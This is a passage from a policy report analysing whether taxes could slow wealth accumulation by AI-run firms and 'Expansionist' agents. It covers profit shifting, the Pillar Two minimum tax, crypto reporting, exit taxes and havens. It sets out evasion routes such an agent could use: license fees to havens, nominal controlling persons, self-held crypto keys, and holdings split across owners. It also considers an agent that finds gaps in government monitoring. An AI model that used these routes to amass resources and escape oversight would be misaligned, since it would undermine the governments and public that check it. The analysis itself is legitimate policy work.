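| 1% | 46 years | 9 years |
| 0.1% | 69 years | 14 years |

*Own calculation, with continuous compounding.*

Better enforcement adds little time. Cutting the untaxed share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent adds 23 years in the first case and less than 5 in the second. The table's figures hold only if the agent leaves its money where it is. If the taxed part grew by 10 percent a year and the untaxed part by 20 percent, an agent that moved all its after-tax earnings to the untaxed part would need only a little over five years instead of 46 (own calculation).

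Imperfect enforcement can still work if it continues every year. If officials found about a tenth of the remaining hidden wealth each year and taxed it from then on, they would cancel a 10-point advantage, as long as the agent hid nothing new. To cancel a 50-point advantage, they would have to find about two fifths of it each year (own calculation).

### Capital that can leave within a year

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile. Owners rarely ship machines abroad, but they can make new investments elsewhere, which has the same effect once the old machines wear out. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country will have twice as much of the capital after around a decade if the return is 5 percent, and in less than a year if it is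 100 percent.

Capital can leave a high-tax country faster when equipment is short-lived. The old rule of thumb was that capital loses 5 to 10 percent of its value a year, but Trammell and Patel cite a finding that GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, lose 30 percent. If the investor stopped replacing these chips in the high-tax country, the other country would have twice as much capital after one year, even at a return of 5 percent (own calculation).

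Factories today also need workers, which ties them to places where people with the right skills live. Robot factories could go almost anywhere. American firms are already building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the workforce. Trammell and Patel add that new technology may let capital operate in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax it. They conclude that as long as countries compete for capital, the tax rate that raises the most revenue will be even lower than it is now.

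Land cannot be moved, so a tax on land and other natural resources would not drive anything abroad. But such a tax cannot take more than those resources earn, which is about 5 percent of world income. An agent with most of its wealth in chips and software would pay little of it.

### Profits that companies book elsewhere

A company can also move its profits without moving its machines. One subsidiary can sell to another at an artificial price or lend to it at a high interest rate. The company can also transfer a patent or an algorithm to a subsidiary in a tax haven and pay that subsidiary to use it. An AI-run firm could do the same with its model. The subsidiary that runs its data centers might earn $20 million in a high-tax country and pay $15 million of that to a sister company in Bermuda as a license fee.

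The arm's-length principle in tax law is meant to prevent this by requiring related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. That price is hard to establish for an AI model that its developer has never licensed to an unrelated company.

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated that multinational companies shift 36 percent of their profits to tax havens. They compared foreign-owned firms' ratio of profits to wages with that of local firms, and treated the excess as profit from elsewhere. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms' profits were about eight times their wage bills, while local firms' profits were about half of theirs. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, extended the series and found that companies shifted $1.04 trillion in 2023. That was 34 percent of the profits they booked outside their home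 countries, up from 4 percent in 1975. The shifting cost governments about 8 percent of their corporate tax revenue.

This method would stop working in an automated economy. A firm with hardly any employees has a very high ratio of profits to wages wherever it operates, so the ratio would no longer show which profits came from abroad.

*Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (2022) found a similar pattern using reports in which companies list their profits country by country. It estimated that companies shifted more than $850 billion in profits in 2017, most of it to countries with effective tax rates below 10 percent. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of Tørsløv and colleagues' study confused ordinary tax competition among developed countries with evasion. It compared this to treating New Yorkers who move to Florida like people who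 hide income in the Cayman Islands. The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but an agent's wealth compounds just as fast when it is held legally in a low-tax country as when it is hidden.

Governments have made some progress against profit shifting. The share of foreign profits that companies shift rose by 0.7 percentage points a year until 2015 and has since fallen by 0.3 points a year, according to Gidron and colleagues. American companies account for the whole decline. Their share fell from over 50 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2023, while that of other companies rose from 27 to 31 percent. The US had just introduced new rules against profit shifting, but it had also cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, which left companies with less to gain from moving profits. A tax high enough to slow an Expansionist agent would make shifting more rewarding again.

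Profit shifting could have a large effect on growth. A firm that earns 20 percent on its capital and reinvests everything would grow by 14 percent under a 30 percent profit tax. If it shifted 34 percent of its profits to places where the tax did not apply, the tax would take only about a fifth of its total profits, and it would grow by 16 percent (own calculation).

### What banks and crypto exchanges report

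Until recently, rich people could hide money from their governments just by opening an account in a country with bank secrecy. In 2010 the US passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which threatened a 30 percent tax on all payments from the US to any foreign bank that failed to report its American customers. Trammell and Patel credit this threat with making Switzerland give up its bank secrecy.

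Other countries followed with the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks report foreigners' accounts to the local tax office, which sends the information to the owner's country every year. The first exchanges were in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore tax evasion by individuals had fallen by about two-thirds in less than ten years, but that about a quarter of the financial wealth in tax havens still escaped tax.

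*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) cites an estimate that governments still lose $169 billion a year to wealthy people who hide money offshore and another $311 billion to profit shifting by multinationals.

The reporting rules cover money in banks and investment accounts, but not a data center, a private model or a house. The US also has not joined the Common Reporting Standard and sends other countries less information than it demands from them, so an agent with American accounts would be less visible to a foreign tax office.

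The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework is supposed to close another gap, which is crypto-assets. In the first group of countries, crypto exchanges and brokers began collecting information about their customers' transactions in 2026, and tax offices will start sharing it with each other in 2027. These rules depend on a company to report the transactions. An agent that stores its own key and pays other agents directly never has to use an exchange, though its activity would be reported when it converted its coins into dollars.

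A more basic problem is that both sets of rules are designed to identify people. When a shell company opens an account, the bank has to identify the "controlling persons" behind it, who must be human beings. If nobody controls the company through ownership, the bank reports a senior manager instead. For a company that an AI runs, that could be an employee who signs forms but makes no decisions. If a company has an active business, the bank generally doesn't have to identify its controlling persons.

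A tax with a high threshold would need to count everything that one AI system controls as a single fortune, even if it is held by companies with different legal owners. To identify these companies, the law could require every company to declare which AI system makes its decisions and who operates that system, and heavily penalize false answers. Cloud companies' records could help check the declarations.

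Officials would still have to decide which agents' holdings to count as one fortune. Companies with rival owners may use copies of the same commercial model, so a shared model is weak evidence of a shared fortune. Loans and gifts between the companies, or a common operator, would be better evidence.

### A minimum tax of 15 percent

The closest thing to a worldwide tax on capital is the global minimum tax on corporate profits, also called Pillar Two. More than 130 countries and territories agreed to it in 2021, and the first of them began applying it in 2024. It covers multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15 percent in some country, a top-up tax makes up the difference.

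The country where the profit arises may collect the top-up tax first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the Income Inclusion Rule. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the Undertaxed Profits Rule. A tax haven that declines to collect the tax therefore loses the revenue to another country.

Tax havens have responded as the designers of Pillar 2 hoped. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large revenue gains, despite earlier fears that higher taxes would drive multinationals away. Ireland expects to collect €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

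Since January 2026, however, companies with American parents have been largely exempt. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) presents this "side by side" arrangement among 147 countries and jurisdictions as a way to keep the system stable. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that American groups are exempt from both the Income Inclusion Rule and the Undertaxed Profits Rule because the US has its own minimum taxes. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but only the US qualified when the OECD announced the package, according to the accounting firm RSM. The participants will review the arrangement by 2029 (Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026)).

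The exemption matters because many of the leading AI companies are American, and the AI-run companies that Delaware is considering would be too. The country where the profit arises can still charge them its own top-up tax. The United Arab Emirates, where American firms are building data centers, has had one since 2025 (The National's *UAE issues new regulation for top-up tax on large corporations* (2026)). Saudi Arabia will introduce one in January 2027 (Ata (2026), in *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*). But a haven that abolished its top-up tax could now attract American groups, because no third country could collect the money in its place and only America's own minimum tax would deter them.

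Even without the exemption, a 15 percent minimum tax would be too low to cancel most growth advantages. If the firm that earns 20 percent kept 1 percent of its assets in a haven with no profit tax, while every other country charged 30 percent, the assets in the haven would overtake the rest after 90 years. If the haven charged 15 percent, this would take 177 years. At a return of 100 percent, the figures are 28 and 54 years (own calculation). The minimum tax is therefore of some use because it roughly doubles the delay, but it does not stop the assets in the haven from overtaking the rest.

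Several details would help an Expansionist agent in particular:

- The rules exempt a small return on equipment and payroll, which will be 5 percent a year in the long run. A firm with $100 million of equipment and $20 million of profit in a haven without taxes would pay 15 percent of $15 million, or $2.25 million (own calculation).
- If a country lets firms write off equipment early, the rules largely treat the postponed tax as if the firm had paid it. A firm that keeps expanding there may never owe the top-up.
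- The €750 million threshold applies to a corporate group, which accountants define by ownership. Companies that answer to the same AI but have different owners would not count as one group.

Countries can also return the money through incentives, and Speck asks whether the minimum tax will start another race to the bottom this way. A government that collected $15 million from a data center and paid it a $10 million subsidy would in effect charge only $5 million. The 2026 package makes more room for tax incentives that reward real activity in a country, and data centers are a clear example of such activity. The higher global rate that the Windfall Trust proposes for the most profitable companies would face the same kind of competition.

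### A treaty under negotiation

The United Nations is writing its own tax treaty, the Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation, after a campaign by African countries led by Nigeria. They argue that rich countries have too much influence over the OECD's rules. Bajpai describes a general convention with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other on settling tax disputes. Governments are meeting in Nairobi from November 30 to December 10, 2026, and plan three more sessions before submitting a text to the General Assembly in September 2027.

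Eight countries voted against the terms of reference: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the UK and the US. The US has said it will reject any outcome of the talks. Many of the leading AI companies are based in the US, so a treaty without it would have limited power over their owners. It could still help other countries tax what those companies sell there.

Negotiators of the UN tax convention have moved slowly. They began drafting the text line by line in August but did not resolve the dispute over taxing rights (Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026)). The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* finds that the revised draft of November 16 still leaves several of the most important questions open.

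Two of the articles under discussion in Nairobi bear directly on wealth that remains untaxed. The draft article on harmful tax practices does not oblige countries to abolish them or to refrain from introducing new ones, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account of the talks by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. African countries want the article to require countries to "adopt" measures rather than "explore" them. France, Germany, Switzerland and others doubt that the convention needs a separate article on the exchange of information, while the African Group, India and Brazil want to keep it. Nothing in these disputes suggests that a worldwide tax on capital is close.

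### Who has the right to tax

Since the 1920s, tax treaties have divided the right to tax income between the country where the owner lives (residence) and the country where the income arises (source). Under a third principle, destination, the country where the customers are collects the tax. Each principle is effective for taxing a different kind of AI agent.

Residence is the strongest basis for a wealth tax, because a country can tax everything its residents own anywhere in the world. It works for an AI-run company whose human owner doesn't move abroad, but is much weaker if the company itself is the taxpayer. Britain, for example, treats a foreign company as resident if its directors manage it from Britain. The nearest equivalent for an AI manager is the location of the data center it runs in, and it could switch to another data center within seconds. A law would do better to rely on where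 the company is registered or where its owner lives.

The legal owner can also move, as a small share of rich Scandinavians did. Many countries respond with an exit tax, which typically treats people who leave as if they had sold their assets on the day of departure. An exit tax is paid only once, so it has to be very high to deter someone with a long horizon. Suppose staying would reduce the growth of a person's wealth by 5 percentage points a year. Someone who expects to pay for another 10 years would rather stay if the exit tax took more than 39 percent of their wealth. For an agent that plans 30 years ahead, the figure is 78 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the horizon lengthens (own calculation). Countries could instead keep taxing former residents for some years after they leave. The US taxes the income of its citizens wherever they live.

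The other tools depend on where a firm's assets and customers are. Suppose two foreign-owned, AI-run firms each own $100 million of equipment. Each makes a profit of $20 million a year on sales of $50 million, and $20 million of those sales are to customers in the country that wants to tax them. The first firm's data centers are in that country, while everything the second firm owns is in a tax haven. To slow either firm's growth from 20 to 14 percent, the country has to collect $6 million a year from it.

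| Tax | Data centers in the country | Everything abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of the value of local equipment | $6 million | $0 |
| 30% of local profits | $6 million | $0 |
| The same, after a $15 million license fee to a foreign sister company | $1.5 million | $0 |
| 30% withholding tax on that fee | $4.5 million | $0 |
| 12% of sales to local customers | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |

*Own calculation. Each firm pays the tax out of its earnings and keeps its customers.*

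### An agent with local data centers

The country can tax the first firm. If the firm moves its profits abroad through a license fee, a withholding tax at the same rate recovers the loss, because the local company must deduct the tax before sending the payment. Many tax treaties reduce such withholding taxes, sometimes to zero, so the country might have to renegotiate them. A withholding tax also applies only to payments sent abroad. If the firm spends its profits on local equipment instead, there is no payment to tax, but the profits stay in the local accounts.

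The simplest tool is a yearly tax on a firm's hardware. Officials can collect it without knowing who owns the firm, which AI runs it or what its model is worth. Electricity meters show roughly how much hardware is running, and if the firm doesn't pay, the government can seize the building or cut off the power. To exempt human-run firms, though, officials would still have to establish who makes the decisions.

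This power over the firm may not last. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year and the firm buys all its new ones abroad, the chips still in the country will be worth only 17 percent of their original value after five years (own calculation). A country can keep the hardware only if it offers something the firm cannot easily get elsewhere, such as cheap electricity, fast connections to customers or protection from theft.

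### An agent with everything abroad

The second firm's only connection to the taxing country is its customers there. A 12 percent tax on local sales raises $2.4 million, short of the $6 million needed. To raise the full amount alone, the country would have to charge 30 percent, which would take three quarters of the profit on those sales (own calculation). The firm would probably raise its prices or leave the market. But if all the countries where it has customers charged 12 percent, together they would collect $6 million without the haven's help.

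The OECD countries tried to agree on something similar, called Pillar One. As Windfall Trust explains, it would divide a quarter of the largest companies' profits above a 10 percent margin among the countries where they have customers. If the second firm were big enough to qualify, $3.75 million of its $20 million profit would be divided this way. At a 30 percent tax rate, the countries would together collect about $1.1 million (own calculation). Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections. In October 2026 the countries in the OECD's tax talks asked for a plan to continue the work (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

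Countries that import their AI could lose ownership of their capital as well as tax revenue. Wossnig simulates a country that pays license fees of about an eighth of its output to foreign AI owners, who gradually acquire about 70 percent of its capital stock. If the fees grow along with automation, the owners end up with nearly all of it. Taxes on local sales or on the fees slow this process, but a wealth tax on residents doesn't apply to the foreign owners.

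A sales tax would collect nothing from the second agent if it stopped selling AI services and instead traded shares from the haven. Countries commonly tax the dividends that foreigners receive but not their gains from selling shares, so the agent would owe little if it bought shares in companies that pay no dividends. Britain, by contrast, charges 0.5 percent on purchases of shares in British companies, wherever the buyer lives, and generally does not recognize the new owner until someone has paid. A country could use the same method to collect a yearly tax on foreign-owned shares. Every company on its territory would pay the tax for its foreign shareholders and deduct it from their holdings. The agent could then avoid the tax only by giving up investments in that country.

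### A haven that no longer needs anyone

All these tools work because the agent or its haven wants something from the taxing countries, such as their power supply, their customers or their companies' shares. The American threat against foreign banks worked for the same reason, since few banks could afford to lose 30 percent of every payment from the US. Trammell and Patel point out that havens have small economies today because a country's output depends mainly on its population and, in the most advanced countries, on how good the latest labor-saving technology is. Larger countries can therefore punish them without much harm to themselves.

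Full automation could reverse this. A haven that attracted most of the world's new capital might soon outgrow all other countries combined and threaten them economically or militarily. As with the untaxed 1 percent, a haven that started with 1 percent of the world's capital and grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest would have more than half after 46 years (own calculation). It could become too strong to punish long before that. Sanctions would work best while the haven still had to import its chips and machinery.

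Trammell and Patel think countries have a strong common interest in an agreement, and they hope AI will make one easier to keep. Better monitoring could quickly expose a cheating government or company. AI could also make threats more credible by committing a country to a punishment it would later be tempted to call off because of the harm to itself. They call this hope "tenuous". An Expansionist agent could use the same abilities to find gaps in the monitoring, and a haven could commit itself just as firmly to retaliate. Much would depend on whether governments had the better AI systems and whether those systems did what the governments wanted.
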